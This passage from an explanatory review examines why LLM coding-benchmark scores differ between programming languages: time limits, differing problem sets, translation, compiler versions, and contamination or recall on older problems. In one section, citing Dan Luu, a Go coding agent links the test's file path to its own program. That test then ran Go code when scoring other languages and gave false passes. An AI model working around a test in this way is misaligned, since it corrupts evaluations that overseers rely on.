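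Strong models may gain more from C++ because they can find methods for problems that need a lot of computing, while weaker models fail those problems in either language. But general ability doesn't fully explain the gain, since o1 and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same score in Python and only o1 scores higher in C++ than in Python.

Training also seems to matter, judging by the two smallest models in the table. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and loses almost all its accuracy in C++. OlympicCoder-7B was trained on C++ solutions to contest problems, also written by DeepSeek-R1, and scores about the same in both languages. Its C++ training seems to have helped it in Python too, while the other model's accuracy in Python barely carried over to C++. The two models may differ in other ways, but the larger versions show a similar pattern. The 32-billion-parameter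 distilled model scored 17.8% in Python and 10.4% in C++, compared with 15.4% and 16.3% for OlympicCoder-32B.

Wang and colleagues also let models revise failed programs after seeing the verdict. Compile errors fell the most, but models had trouble fixing programs that ran out of time, which were the most common failures. The message "time limit exceeded" doesn't indicate which faster method to use. If the existing method would be fast enough in C++, translating the program may be easier than finding a better method.

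### Similar totals, different problems

Souza, Gheyi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of translation on a small scale in *Code Generation with Small Language Models*. An expert reviewed 21 problems that Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, had failed in Python. For three of them, the expert judged the method correct but the program too slow. When Phi-4 rewrote these three programs in C++ with the same logic, two passed. The third problem, rated only 1200, needed a method with far fewer steps. Some methods are too slow even in C++. For example, checking all pairs in a list of 100,000 numbers takes about 5 billion steps, or 10 seconds in C++ at the speed assumed above.

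Python solutions can sometimes also be made faster. On another problem, the expert found that Phi-4's Python solution was logically sound but needed lists instead of dictionaries and loops instead of recursion. This is one way two models can use the same method and still get different Python scores.

The main comparison covered 280 Codeforces problems, 20 at each rating from 800 to 2100. Phi-4 wrote three answers to each problem in each language, and Codeforces judged them. Phi-4 solved 178 problems (63.6%) at least once in Python and 171 (61.1%) in C++. It solved 143 in both languages, 35 only in Python and 28 only in C++.

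Of the 28 problems the model solved only in C++, 25 had ratings above 1500. This fits the idea that C++ helps more as problems get harder, but it doesn't prove that C++ overtook Python on the harder problems. C++ was ahead on those only if fewer than 25 of the 35 problems the model solved only in Python also had ratings above 1500.

The failed Python answers to the C++-only problems also suggest that speed was only part of the reason. Among these answers, Souza and colleagues count 12 time limit failures, 18 wrong answers and 9 runtime errors. Chance probably explains some of the differences between the two sets of problems, since Phi-4 often solved a problem on one attempt and failed it on another.

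Combining the two languages raised the total to 206 problems (73.6%), and Souza and colleagues recommend trying both. But the combined result uses six answers per problem instead of three. In Python, the score rose from 48.3% with one answer to 58.8% with two and 63.6% with three. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, the score would reach about 67% with six answers. By this rough estimate, more than a third of the 10-point gain came from the extra attempts, and the rest from using a second language.

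Time limits seem to matter more for stronger models in the same study. Souza and colleagues took the 38 problems that OpenAI's o3-mini-high had failed and gave o1 three attempts at each. o1 solved three of them. On the other 35, they count 30 time limit failures and 14 wrong answers. The study's standard prompt specifies Python, so some of these programs might have passed in a faster language. But another strong model had already failed these problems, which probably made the share of slow programs unusually high.

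### Gaps between languages with looser limits

Difficulty could also widen the gap between languages when programs have plenty of time to run, because longer programs give a model more chances to break a language's rules. PROBE provides some evidence of this. Averaged over five languages, compile errors rose from 2% of GPT-4.1-mini's results on the easiest problems to 10% on the hardest. For Qwen2.5 14B, they rose from 13% to 39%, and the increase was probably steeper outside Python. If its compile errors in Python stayed near 1% at every difficulty level, the average for the other four languages rose from about 16% to 48%.

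The gap in accuracy did not necessarily grow as well. Qwen2.5 14B's pass@1 fell from 44% on the easiest problems to 2% on the hardest, averaged over the five languages. When a model solves almost nothing in any language, its accuracy can't differ much between languages. Nogueira and colleagues report that accuracy falls with difficulty in each language and for each model, but this can happen whether the gap grows, shrinks or stays the same.

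PROBE also measures how closely the models' programs resemble correct human solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. From the easiest level to the hardest, this similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.40 in C++, from 0.66 to 0.32 in C and from 0.61 to 0.28 in Python. The differences between these languages barely changed. But similarity is only a rough guide to correctness, and PROBE has no similarity scores for Rust, where the smaller models had the most trouble.

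Comparing gaps in percentage points can be misleading. Suppose that using Rust instead of Python halves a model's odds of success on every problem. A score of 90% in Python then becomes 82% in Rust, 50% becomes 33%, and 5% becomes 2.6%. The gap goes from 8 points to 17 and then to about 2, although the handicap stays the same. In the Elo formula, halving the odds is equivalent to lowering the model's rating by about 120 points. Such a handicap would look largest on problems the model solves about half the time, and small on very easy and very hard ones.

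Python's speed was still a problem under PROBE's loose limits. Averaged over the six models, 12% of Python results and 8% of C++ results were timeouts, and every model had more timeouts in Python. Some C++ programs couldn't time out because they didn't compile, but this can't explain the gap for GPT-4.1-mini, which timed out on 5% of its Python results and 3% of its C++ results, since only 3% of its C++ results were compile errors. Python still had the higher average accuracy because its programs almost always compiled.

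### Why Python can still lead on average

The tests disagree about which language is better partly because they include different models and problems.

| Test | Time limits | C++ score minus Python score |
|---|---|---|
| PROBE, by Nogueira and colleagues | Three times the slowest human solution in the same language | −2 points on average (tests passed) |
| Multi-LCB, by Ivanova and colleagues | 6 seconds per test in every language | −4 points on average |
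| Phi-4, by Souza and colleagues | Set by Codeforces | −0.6 points |
| OJBench, by Wang and colleagues | Same conditions for both languages | −0.1 points on average |
| CF-Div2-Stepfun, in *Step 3.5 Flash* | Doubled for Python | +8.4 points on average |

The time limits alone don't explain these differences. CF-Div2-Stepfun gives Python extra time, yet it shows the largest advantage for C++. Its eight models are newer and mostly much stronger than those in the other tests, so they can solve more of the problems where execution speed matters. They also appear to write C++ well, which removes much of the advantage Python has with weaker models.

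Multi-LCB shows a smaller version of the same pattern. Its average score across models is higher in Python, partly because some of the models were trained with a focus on Python. But the five sets of scores with the highest averages over all twelve languages were each 1.2 to 2.1 points higher in C++ than in Python. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, though all five are in the same direction. The models that Hadhoud and colleagues tested also generally did better in C++.

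Models disagreed most on OJBench, although the average difference between the languages was only −0.1 points. Switching from Python to C++ raised o4-mini's score by nearly 13 points and lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's by more than 8. On a hard contest problem, a strong model with good C++ training will usually do better in C++, but a model trained mainly on Python solutions may do much worse, because C++'s speed helps only if the model can write a correct program in it.

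## Comparisons in which languages are not tested alike

The last two sections compared languages on the same problems. Many published comparisons use different problems for different languages, and others run one language's programs under worse conditions than another's. The resulting gaps can be larger than any real difference in how well a model writes the languages, and they can favor the language it writes less well. In AutoCodeBench, a benchmark from Tencent, some leading models appear to be twice as good at Elixir as at Python, a much more common language.

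### Easier problems in Elixir

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages, with 184 to 200 problems in each. Between them, the models solved 97.5% of the Elixir problems but only 63.3% of the Python problems. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4 scored 80.3% in Elixir and 40.3% in Python. But in the LeetCode test described earlier, which used the same problems in both languages, four of the five models did much worse in Elixir than in Python.

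AutoCodeBench uses different problems for Elixir and Python, and a language model wrote both sets. For each problem in Python and five other languages, DeepSeek-V3 turned a piece of real code from GitHub into a short, self-contained solution. It then wrote test inputs, and running the solution on them gave the expected outputs. Finally, it wrote a problem statement to fit the solution and its tests. Every problem therefore has at least one program that passes.

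For the other 14 languages, Chou and colleagues translated problems left over from the same pool. They translated Python problems into Elixir, Java problems into Kotlin and C++ problems into Rust. The Elixir problems are therefore not translations of those in the Python test.

Chou and colleagues then removed problems that were too easy. They had a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each problem ten times and discarded any it solved every time. This removed about a quarter of the Python problems.

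Which problems this filter removes depends on how well the small model knows each language. Suppose the model solves an easy problem 99% of the time in Python but only 70% of the time in Elixir, because it sometimes gets the syntax wrong. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, in Python and 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, in Elixir. The filter would probably remove the problem from a Python set but keep it in an Elixir set. Chou and colleagues suggest that the filter missed easy problems in less common languages.

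The paper's own figures give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Removing the easy problems from a sample of 3,600 in the six original languages lowered five models' scores by 18 to 23 points. If the filter removed few of the easy problems in Elixir, that could explain about half of Claude Opus 4's 40-point gap.

Flawed Python problems may explain some of the rest. Human annotators judged only 83.5% of the Python problems valid. The most common flaw was an incomplete statement, such as one omitting a function name the tests relied on. If Claude Opus 4 failed all the flawed problems, its score on the valid ones would be 40.3/83.5, or 48%. The annotators didn't check the Elixir problems, but few of those can be impossible, because the models left only 5 of 198 unsolved, compared with 72 of 196 in Python. Translation may also have favoured simpler problems, since a complicated program is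 more likely to contain something that doesn't translate.

A smaller version of the benchmark, AutoCodeBench-Lite, shows how much the gap depends on the choice of problems. Chou and colleagues dropped problems that received fewer than two correct answers across all the models, then kept the roughly 1,500 remaining problems with the fewest correct answers.

| Model (reasoning on) | Full set: Elixir | Full set: Python | Lite: Elixir | Lite: Python |
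|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.3% | 40.3% | 65.6% | 56.9% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 40.8% | 63.9% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77.3% | 38.8% | 60.7% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 40.3% | 62.3% | 56.9% |
| Grok-4 | 76.8% | 41.2% | 59.0% | 60.9% |

On Lite, Claude Opus 4's lead in Elixir shrank from 40 points to 9, and Grok-4's disappeared. Lite removed 131 Python problems, including the 72 that no model had solved, and 137 Elixir problems, apparently mostly because too many models had solved them. Choosing problems by how many models solve them brings the languages' scores closer together, so Lite can't show that the models are equally good at Elixir and Python.

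Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 35.4% of the Elixir problems in the full set and 12.2% of the Python problems. It's hard to believe that such a small model knows Elixir three times as well as Python, so the high Elixir scores are almost certainly due to the problems rather than the language.

AutoCodeBench's difficulty labels have the same weakness as its filter. A problem is hard if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite never solved it in ten attempts, medium if it succeeded one to five times, and easy if it succeeded more often. An Elixir problem may be labeled hard only because this model is bad at writing Elixir. The scores can still rank models within one language, because all the models answered the same problems.

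### What translation can break

Translating one set of exercises into every language avoids this problem but creates others. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) used fixed rules, not a language model, to translate HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, into 18 languages. The rules only had to convert each function's first line, description and tests, since the model being tested writes the rest. A later version of Codex solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python and did about equally well in C++, JavaScript, Scala and TypeScript.

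Even a simple test can break when it is translated into another programming language. In Python, `==` compares two lists item by item. In JavaScript, it checks whether they are the same list in memory, so `[1, 2] == [1, 2]` is false. A literal translation from Python to JavaScript would therefore reject every correct program that returns a list. Cassano and colleagues replaced the comparison with a library function that compares the lists' contents.

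Types cause similar problems. A Python function can return either a number or `None`, meaning no value. The Rust version of that function must return the number 5 as `Some(5)`, and a test that expects a plain `5` won't compile. JavaScript has no tuples (fixed groups of values), so Python's lists and tuples both become JavaScript arrays.

A few problems can't be translated. Cassano and colleagues left out three HumanEval problems in every language. They left out up to five more in some typed languages because those languages had no equivalent for a Python type. Losing five of the remaining 161 problems can change a score by up to about 3 points.

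Small choices in the prompt also affect scores. Perl passes a function's inputs as one unnamed list, so Cassano and colleagues added code to the prompt that gave each input a name. Without that code, Codex's Perl score fell by 8 points. Writing the description as a multi-line comment instead of several single-line ones lowered the PHP score by 3.1 points and raised the Racket score by 1.9. For comparison, the average gap between Python and Java in Multi-LCB is 3.7 points.

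### Tasks from real projects

Researchers can translate a contest problem into another programming language, but a bug in a C++ project usually has no counterpart in Python. Benchmarks built from real projects therefore test each language on different tasks.

In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,590 tasks from 58 projects in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. The tasks range from writing one missing function to building a whole project from a description. The best results were 71.7% for functions, 76.7% for files and 31.0% for whole projects, and they varied widely between languages.

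Yang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for drawing small and large tasks from different sources, which makes it unclear what causes a difference in scores. They solve this by using the same projects for tasks of every size. But their Python projects differ from their C++ projects, so the benchmark compares task sizes more fairly than languages. It also has only about 12 projects per language on average, so when the task is to build a whole project, one success or failure changes a language's score by 8 or 9 points.

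Whole projects that built successfully usually passed most of their tests, so getting them to build was much of the difficulty. A language's score therefore depends partly on its build tools and on how many outside libraries the chosen projects need. Neither factor matters much for a contest program in a single file.

*Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) gave models reports of real bugs and had them write tests that fail on the faulty code and pass once the bug is fixed. It covered 12 combinations of a model and an agent, which is software that lets the model read files and run commands. In all 12, scores were above the overall average for Python and below it for Go and C++. The table shows scores for Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, in five of the eight languages.

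| Language | Projects | Average project size (lines of code) | Average lines changed in the developers' own tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12 | 704,000 | 24 | 82.5% |
| Rust | 10 | 93,000 | 122 | 71.1% |
| Go | 3 | 102,000 | 123 | 62.2% |
| C++ | 5 | 994,000 | 294 | 52.5% |
| Java | 9 | 904,000 | 79 | 50.0% |

Kusama and colleagues warn that the low C++ scores may be partly due to the tasks themselves. The C++ tasks come from the largest projects, and the developers' own tests for them changed about 12 times as many lines as those for the Python tasks. A model that writes equally good tests in both languages could still score lower in C++ because it has more to write and more code to understand.

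Size doesn't explain every gap. Rust and Go are almost the same on both measures, yet Rust scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations. Models may be better at Rust, but all the Go tasks come from three projects, so an unusual way of organising tests in one of them could lower the score for the whole language. The samples are also small. The scores come from a subset of 340 tasks, and the percentages are consistent with 40 or 45 tasks per language, so the 30-point gap between Python and C++ is a difference of 12 tasks out of 40.

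The choice of agent can change which language a model scores higher in. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 47.5% in Python and 35.6% in TypeScript with an agent called MSWE-agent. With MOpenHands, another agent, it scored 57.5% in Python and 66.7% in TypeScript on the same tasks.

### Old compilers and a gap in JavaScript

Even when the problems are identical, the software that runs the programs can favour some languages. The main text of Ivanova and colleagues' Multi-LCB paper lists OpenJDK 21 for Java and .NET 8 for C#, both released in 2023. The appendix instead lists OpenJDK 8, from 2014, and Mono 6.12, an older system for running C#. It also lists Scala 2.11.8, from 2016.

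If the appendix is right, some correct modern programs would not have compiled. C# gained a built-in priority queue, which is useful in many shortest-path programs, only in 2021, and Mono 6.12 doesn't include it. Scala added `toIntOption`, which safely converts text to an integer, in 2019.

GPT-OSS-120B's results fit this explanation. At medium reasoning effort, it scored 57.3% in C# and 54.1% in Scala, but at least 66% in each of the other ten languages. C# and Scala were also the two weakest languages for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, and for both models at low effort. With ten attempts per problem, GPT-OSS-120B nearly closed both gaps, as would happen if it used newer features in some programs and avoided them in others.

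Other results fit the old-compiler explanation less well. Java's listed version is even older than Scala's, yet GPT-OSS-120B scored 70.4% in Java. Under the same conditions, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored only 4 or 5 points lower in C# and Scala than in Python. Old compilers may have hurt only models that tend to use newer language features, or GPT-OSS-120B may be less reliable in C# and Scala. Rerunning its saved programs with current compilers would show which explanation is right.

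Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's gap between JavaScript (6.3%) and TypeScript (28.8%) is harder to explain. The gap also appears on the full set of 1,055 problems, where the model scored 5.7% in JavaScript and 38.7% in TypeScript. Other models did not show this gap. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 70% in both languages, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did better in JavaScript than in TypeScript.

One possible cause is the way the testing software extracts the program from the model's answer. Ivanova and colleagues stopped each answer at three backticks, the mark that closes a block of code. If a model writes this mark too early, the extracted program is incomplete or empty. But they report that models of this size produced almost no empty programs, so if this is the cause, the mark must have cut programs off partway through.

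Another possible cause is the way the programs read input. The JavaScript programs ran on one system, Node.js, and the TypeScript programs on another, Deno, so code that reads input correctly on one may fail on the other. Raising a model's temperature setting makes its output more random. When Ivanova and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the model's pass@5 nearly doubled in JavaScript, from 13.4% to 26.1%, but rose only from 31.2% to 36.7% in TypeScript. This suggests that the model tended to repeat some mistake in JavaScript, which more random output may sometimes have avoided. Neither cause is established, but reading a few dozen of the failed programs would probably settle the question.

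### Failures caused by the order of scoring

A programmer named Endoh had a coding agent write minigit, a small version-control program, in many languages. The only failures in 600 runs were in Rust and Haskell. Endoh suggested that difficult features such as Rust's ownership rules might make those languages harder for AI.

The software engineer Dan Luu, in *What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, traced the Rust failures to a scoring mistake. One test looked for the program in the wrong folder, so Rust programs failed it however good they were. Later, the first agent working in Go worked around this by linking the file path the test used to its own program. From then on, that test ran the Go program whichever language it was supposed to score. Rust had failed only because it was tested before Go. When Luu scored the Rust programs properly, they passed every test.

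The mistake also made the later passes meaningless, because the test was running someone else's program. Another test reported a pass even when its main check failed.

A single detail of a task can also sharply lower a language's score. In his own experiment, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write programs to decompress files in the Zstandard format. At medium effort, 36 of 40 Clojure programs failed tests because they used a number conversion that rejects values from 128 to 255, which are common in compressed files. Clojure did much better on a second task, converting documents between formats. Luu therefore warns against judging any single language from his two tasks. He also writes that the common claim that Elixir suits language models especially well seems wrong.

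### What a reader can check

A quick first check is to compare the number of problems in each language. AutoCodeBench has 196 in Python and 198 in Elixir, so the sets can't be identical. Equal numbers don't prove that the problems are the same, so it also helps to read how the researchers chose or translated them. If the problems differ and even very small models do far better in a rare language than in Python, the rare language probably has easier problems. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) controlled for difficulty across Python, Java, Rust and OCaml and still found large differences in how much text agents generated, but it did not measure accuracy.

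When tasks come from real projects, the number of projects matters as much as the number of tasks. If a gap between languages disappears when one project is left out, it is weak evidence about the languages themselves. Comparing models within one language is safer because they all face the same tasks. For example, with Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved 52.5% of the C++ tasks in Multi-SWT-Bench and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 37.5%, and the size of the C++ projects can't explain that difference.

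A reader can check the testing setup by looking up the compiler versions and seeing whether one language has unusually many compile or runtime errors. A large gap between similar languages, such as JavaScript and TypeScript, is another warning sign. The most direct check is to run programs already known to be correct, such as human solutions that contest sites have accepted in many languages. If these fail in the benchmark's setup, the setup or its tests are at fault.

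## How the age of a problem changes its score

Even with identical problems and a sound testing setup, a model's score depends on when the problems were published. Language models learn from public text and code, which may include a test problem and its solution. Researchers call this contamination. It can only affect problems published before the model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. On those problems, the model may recall a published solution instead of working one out.

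*Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) defines recall as reconstructing a correct program from stored knowledge, even if the model has never seen that exact code. The paper treats recall as a useful skill, and it is enough for someone who needs a standard sorting routine. But a pass rate on familiar problems mixes recall with reasoning, so it is a poor guide to how the model will do on a new problem.

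### How recall distorts comparisons

Suppose a model recalls a correct solution to a share *r* of the old problems, and solves the rest at the same rate *s* as new problems. Then

score on old problems = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*.

If *r* is 50% and the model solves 90% of new easy problems and 20% of new hard ones, it scores 95% on old easy problems and 60% on old hard ones. Recall adds 5 points on easy problems and 40 on hard ones, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to 35.

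Recall can also distort comparisons between languages. People have had more time to post solutions to older problems, and most of these solutions are in a few popular languages. A model's training data may therefore include dozens of Java solutions to a problem and none in Elixir. Testing the model on the same problem in both languages doesn't remove Java's advantage. The distortion is smaller if the model can reproduce the method from the Java solutions in Elixir.

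### GPT-3.5 on old and new LeetCode problems

In a well-known study of this effect, *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, on 728 LeetCode problems. They describe 374 of these as coming from before 2021 and 354 from after, but the actual dividing date was 1 January 2022. In each group, about half the problems were medium, a quarter easy and a quarter hard. GPT-3.5 wrote one answer to each problem in each of five languages, and LeetCode judged the programs.

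| Language | Easy, old | Easy, new | Medium, old | Medium, new | Hard, old | Hard, new | All, old | All, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 76.3% | 48.9% | 46.5% | 5.9% | 18.3% | 0% | 47.2% | 15.4% |
| C++ | 89.2% | 51.1% | 70.6% | 13.4% | 42.6% | 0% | 68.6% | 19.4% |
| Java | 94.1% | 50.0% | 78.2% | 15.1% | 52.8% | 0% | 76.4% | 20.2% |
| Python | 96.0% | 57.3% | 79.1% | 18.1% | 45.6% | 2.2% | 75.4% | 23.9% |
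| JavaScript | 93.1% | 55.1% | 80.5% | 17.0% | 42.2% | 1.1% | 74.4% | 22.5% |
| Average | 89.8% | 52.5% | 71.0% | 13.9% | 40.1% | 0.7% | 68.4% | 20.3% |

On the new hard problems, GPT-3.5 wrote only three correct programs in about 450 attempts. Its Python scores on the old problems are close to the 92%, 79% and 51% that Li and Krishnamachari found for the same model, which suggests that most of their problems were also old.

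If the old and new problems were equally difficult, the formula implies that GPT-3.5 recalled 79% of the old easy problems, 66% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. Recall would then account for nearly all its success on old hard problems. The steepest drop in accuracy on old problems is from medium to hard, at 31 points compared with 19 from easy to medium. On new problems, the steepest drop is from easy to medium, at 39 points compared with 13 from medium to hard.

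The gap between Python and C shrinks from 28 points on old problems to less than 9 on new ones. By the same formula, GPT-3.5 recalled 38% of the old problems in C and between 61% and 70% in the other four languages. That would make sense if LeetCode users post fewer solutions in C. The other four languages score close to one another on both old and new problems, although Java is a point ahead of Python on old problems and almost 4 points behind on new ones.

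Liu and colleagues also looked for direct signs of copying by comparing 250 of the programs, half of them for old problems, with five human solutions each. None was identical to a human solution, but six programs for old problems differed from one only in the names of variables or functions. They found no such matches for new problems. This is weak evidence of copying, because short correct programs often look alike and GPT-3.5 wrote far fewer correct programs for the new problems.

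A few failures also suggest recall of older problems. LeetCode problem 2449 requires a function called `makeSimilar`, but GPT-3.5 named it `minOperations`, the name used in the older problem 1658, so the program failed to compile. The model could also have guessed that name from the new problem's title, which begins "Minimum Number of Operations".

### What GPT-3.5 could repair

Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 its failed programs with LeetCode's error messages and allowed up to five revisions. It fixed 25 of 157 wrong answers (16%), 21 of them on the first revision. It fixed 16 of 35 on easy problems, 7 of 89 on medium ones and 2 of 33 on hard ones. In 62 of the 157 cases, the program used an algorithm that didn't fit the problem, so fixing it meant starting again.

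GPT-3.5 was better at removing errors than at producing a correct program:

- **Compile errors:** It removed the error from 115 of about 155 programs, but only 40 passed all the tests. These figures leave out 159 cases in which it had returned an empty function.
- **Runtime errors:** It removed the error from 143 of 184 programs, and 52 passed.
- **Time limit exceeded:** Of 140 slow programs, 44 passed after revision and 64 became wrong answers.

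About three-quarters of wrong answers were on new problems, so the low repair rate mostly reflects problems that GPT-3.5 could not have memorised. Wrong answers also account for most of the difference between old and new problems, rising from 17% of results on old problems to 58% on new ones, while compile and runtime errors together rose only from 13% to 16%. GPT-3.5 could still write code that ran for new problems, but its method was usually wrong.

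### Scoring only problems newer than the model

LiveCodeBench records each problem's release date, so testers can limit a model's score to problems released after its training cutoff. To compare several models fairly, they have to use only problems released after the latest of the models' cutoffs. The benchmark must keep adding problems so that newer models can be tested this way.

Filtering by date leaves only about 131 of Multi-LCB's 1,055 problems in the February to May 2025 set that Ivanova and colleagues treat as unseen.

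Comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff relies on cutoff dates that are often uncertain. Ivanova and colleagues list a cutoff of 5 August 2025 for the GPT-OSS models, which is later than all the problems in their supposedly unseen set. OpenAI released the models that day, so the listed date is probably a mistake. They give no date for several other models. Even a correct date may not show that a problem was new to the model, because developers can fine-tune a finished model on newer problems, and a new problem may closely resemble an old one.

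### Multi-LCB's scores by release date

Ivanova and colleagues report that scores fall on newer problems and conclude that contamination differs between languages. Their results for Qwen3-235B-Thinking can be used to check this. Each set of problems in the table includes the sets to its right.

| Language | All 1,055 problems | July 2024 to May 2025 | February to May 2025 | Fall from first to last (points) |
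|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 65.0% | 54.1% | 49.4% | 15.6 |
| JavaScript | 80.8% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 13.8 |
| Java | 85.9% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 12.0 |
| Python | 85.6% | 76.7% | 74.0% | 11.6 |
| Rust | 58.8% | 50.9% | 47.7% | 11.1 |
| C++ | 86.6% | 78.3% | 75.8% | 10.8 |
| Scala | 66.1% | 56.9% | 57.6% | 8.5 |
| Kotlin | 75.7% | 64.6% | 67.7% | 8.0 |
| Go | 60.0% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 3.3 |

The falls in score differ between languages, but they don't follow popularity. Go has one of the smallest falls and Ruby one of the largest. In the GitHub ranking that Ivanova and colleagues cite, Go is third, behind Python and Java, and Ruby is eighth. If popular languages had more contamination, Go's score should fall more than Ruby's.

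All ten Qwen3 models with scores for both periods lost fewer points in Go than in Python. The average fall was 8 points in Go and 17 in Python. But Ruby's average fall was 15 points, the same as Java's.

Part of the reason may be that Go's compiler rejects any program with an unused variable or import. Such mistakes would lower scores on both old and new problems, so Go scores would start lower and have less far to fall. If these mistakes made a fixed share of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's Go programs fail, its Go score should have fallen by the same proportion as its Python score, to about 52%. It fell only to 56.7%, a difference of about six problems, which could be due to chance.

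Eight of the ten Qwen3 models did better in Kotlin on the newest problems than on the larger set from July 2024 on, but nine did worse in Python. Neither recall nor harder problems should cause this difference between the languages. The scores for the different periods may come from runs with different settings. If so, some of the other differences between languages may be artefacts too.

In an appendix, Ivanova and colleagues attribute the decline to "systematic factors rather than language-specific issues", naming contamination and harder problems as possible causes. This model scored lower on new problems in every language, but the scores don't establish that contamination differs by language.

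### Are the newer problems harder?

LiveCodeBench's later problems include a larger share of hard ones. Of its first 511 problems, 123 were labelled hard, or 24%. The full set of 1,055 has 350 hard problems, so 227 of the 544 added later were hard, or 42%. A model that solves 95% of the easy and medium problems and 70% of the hard ones would score about 4 points lower on the later problems because of this change alone.

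Comparing old and new problems of equal difficulty removes this effect. Liu and colleagues partly did so by using the same mix of LeetCode levels in both groups. They also report how often people's submissions were accepted. For new problems, the rate was 66% on those GPT-3.5 solved and 48% on those it failed. For old problems, the rates were 55% and 47%. Weighting these rates by GPT-3.5's success rates gives an average of about 52% for both groups. The new problems were therefore probably not much harder for people, although different people may have attempted them. Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain why GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 68% on old problems to 20% on new ones.

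Contest ratings give a finer match, but they measure how difficult problems are for people. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the ratings of all three models tracked fell sharply over recent contests. o4-mini-high dropped from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points, ending around 1400. The paper suggests that contest organisers may have started choosing problems that exploit models' weaknesses, to make AI less useful for cheating. Such problems would be harder for models but not for people, so matching by human ratings would not correct for the change.

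### Looking for a sudden drop

Problem difficulty usually changes gradually, while recall should stop at a model's training cutoff, so a sudden drop in scores at that date would suggest recall. Ivanova and colleagues report such step-like drops in their monthly scores. But most of the strongest models they tested have listed cutoffs in October or November 2024, so a batch of harder problems that autumn could have caused similar drops.

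*InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive problems, found no sudden drop in scores for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, its method would make a drop hard to see, because it averages scores on all problems from a given year onward, then moves the starting year forward.

Suppose there are equally many problems from each year from 2018 to 2025, and a model solves 80% of those up to 2023 and 40% of the later ones. As the starting year moves from 2018 to 2024, the average over the remaining problems falls from 70% to 40%. It never falls by more than about 13 points from one starting year to the next, although the model's score drops by 40 points between the 2023 and 2024 problems.

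More generally, comparing scores before and after a cutoff can't show how much recall contributed. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove this for models that forecast real events. They tested five leading models on questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because models know more about events close to their cutoff. Steady scores don't rule out recall either, because a model's unaided ability may rise as recall contributes less.

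### Comparing models with different cutoffs

One remedy that Zhang and Stadie describe is to add a second model that could not have memorised any of the questions. Its change in score shows what would have happened without recall:

effect of recall = fall in the first model's score − fall in the second model's score.

Suppose one model's training data ends in December 2023 and another's in December 2022. The first model scores 70% on problems from 2023 and 50% on problems from 2024, while the second scores 50% and 42%. The second model saw neither set in training, so its 8-point drop reflects the greater difficulty of the 2024 problems. The remaining 12 points of the first model's 20-point drop would then come from its recall of the 2023 problems.

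Multi-LCB's Python scores allow a rough version of this test. Three older models have listed cutoffs of March 2024 or earlier, so every problem from July 2024 on should be new to them. Nine Qwen3 models have a listed cutoff of October 2024, so they could have seen the problems from July to October.

| Model | Listed cutoff | July 2024 to May 2025 | February to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | August 2023 | 17.5% | 17.2% |
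| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | March 2024 | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | March 2024 | 27.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | October 2024 | 49.9% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | October 2024 | 63.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | October 2024 | 76.7% | 74.0% |

The three older models scored about the same on both sets, while all nine Qwen3 models did worse on the newest problems, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Recall would produce this pattern, but so could an increase in the difficulty of the medium and hard problems. The older models are much weaker and probably solve mainly easy problems, so such an increase would barely affect their scores. Zhang and Stadie warn that comparing against a model that is too weak makes the effect of recall look larger than it is. A fairer test would use two models of similar strength with different training cutoffs.

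### Rewording and altering old problems

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword LiveCodeBench problems while keeping their solutions, and the fall in scores after the cutoff disappeared. Rewording makes a solution harder to recall without changing it, so the fall should have remained if new problems were simply harder. The result favours recall over difficulty as the explanation for the original fall.

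The same paper reports a similar contrast in questions based on mathematics and physics papers. When models had to fill in missing words from abstracts, most did worse on papers published after their cutoff. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fell from 48.1% to 42.9%. On reasoning questions that a language model had written from the same collection, eight models averaged about 2 points higher for papers published after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether scores fall depends heavily on how researchers write the questions.

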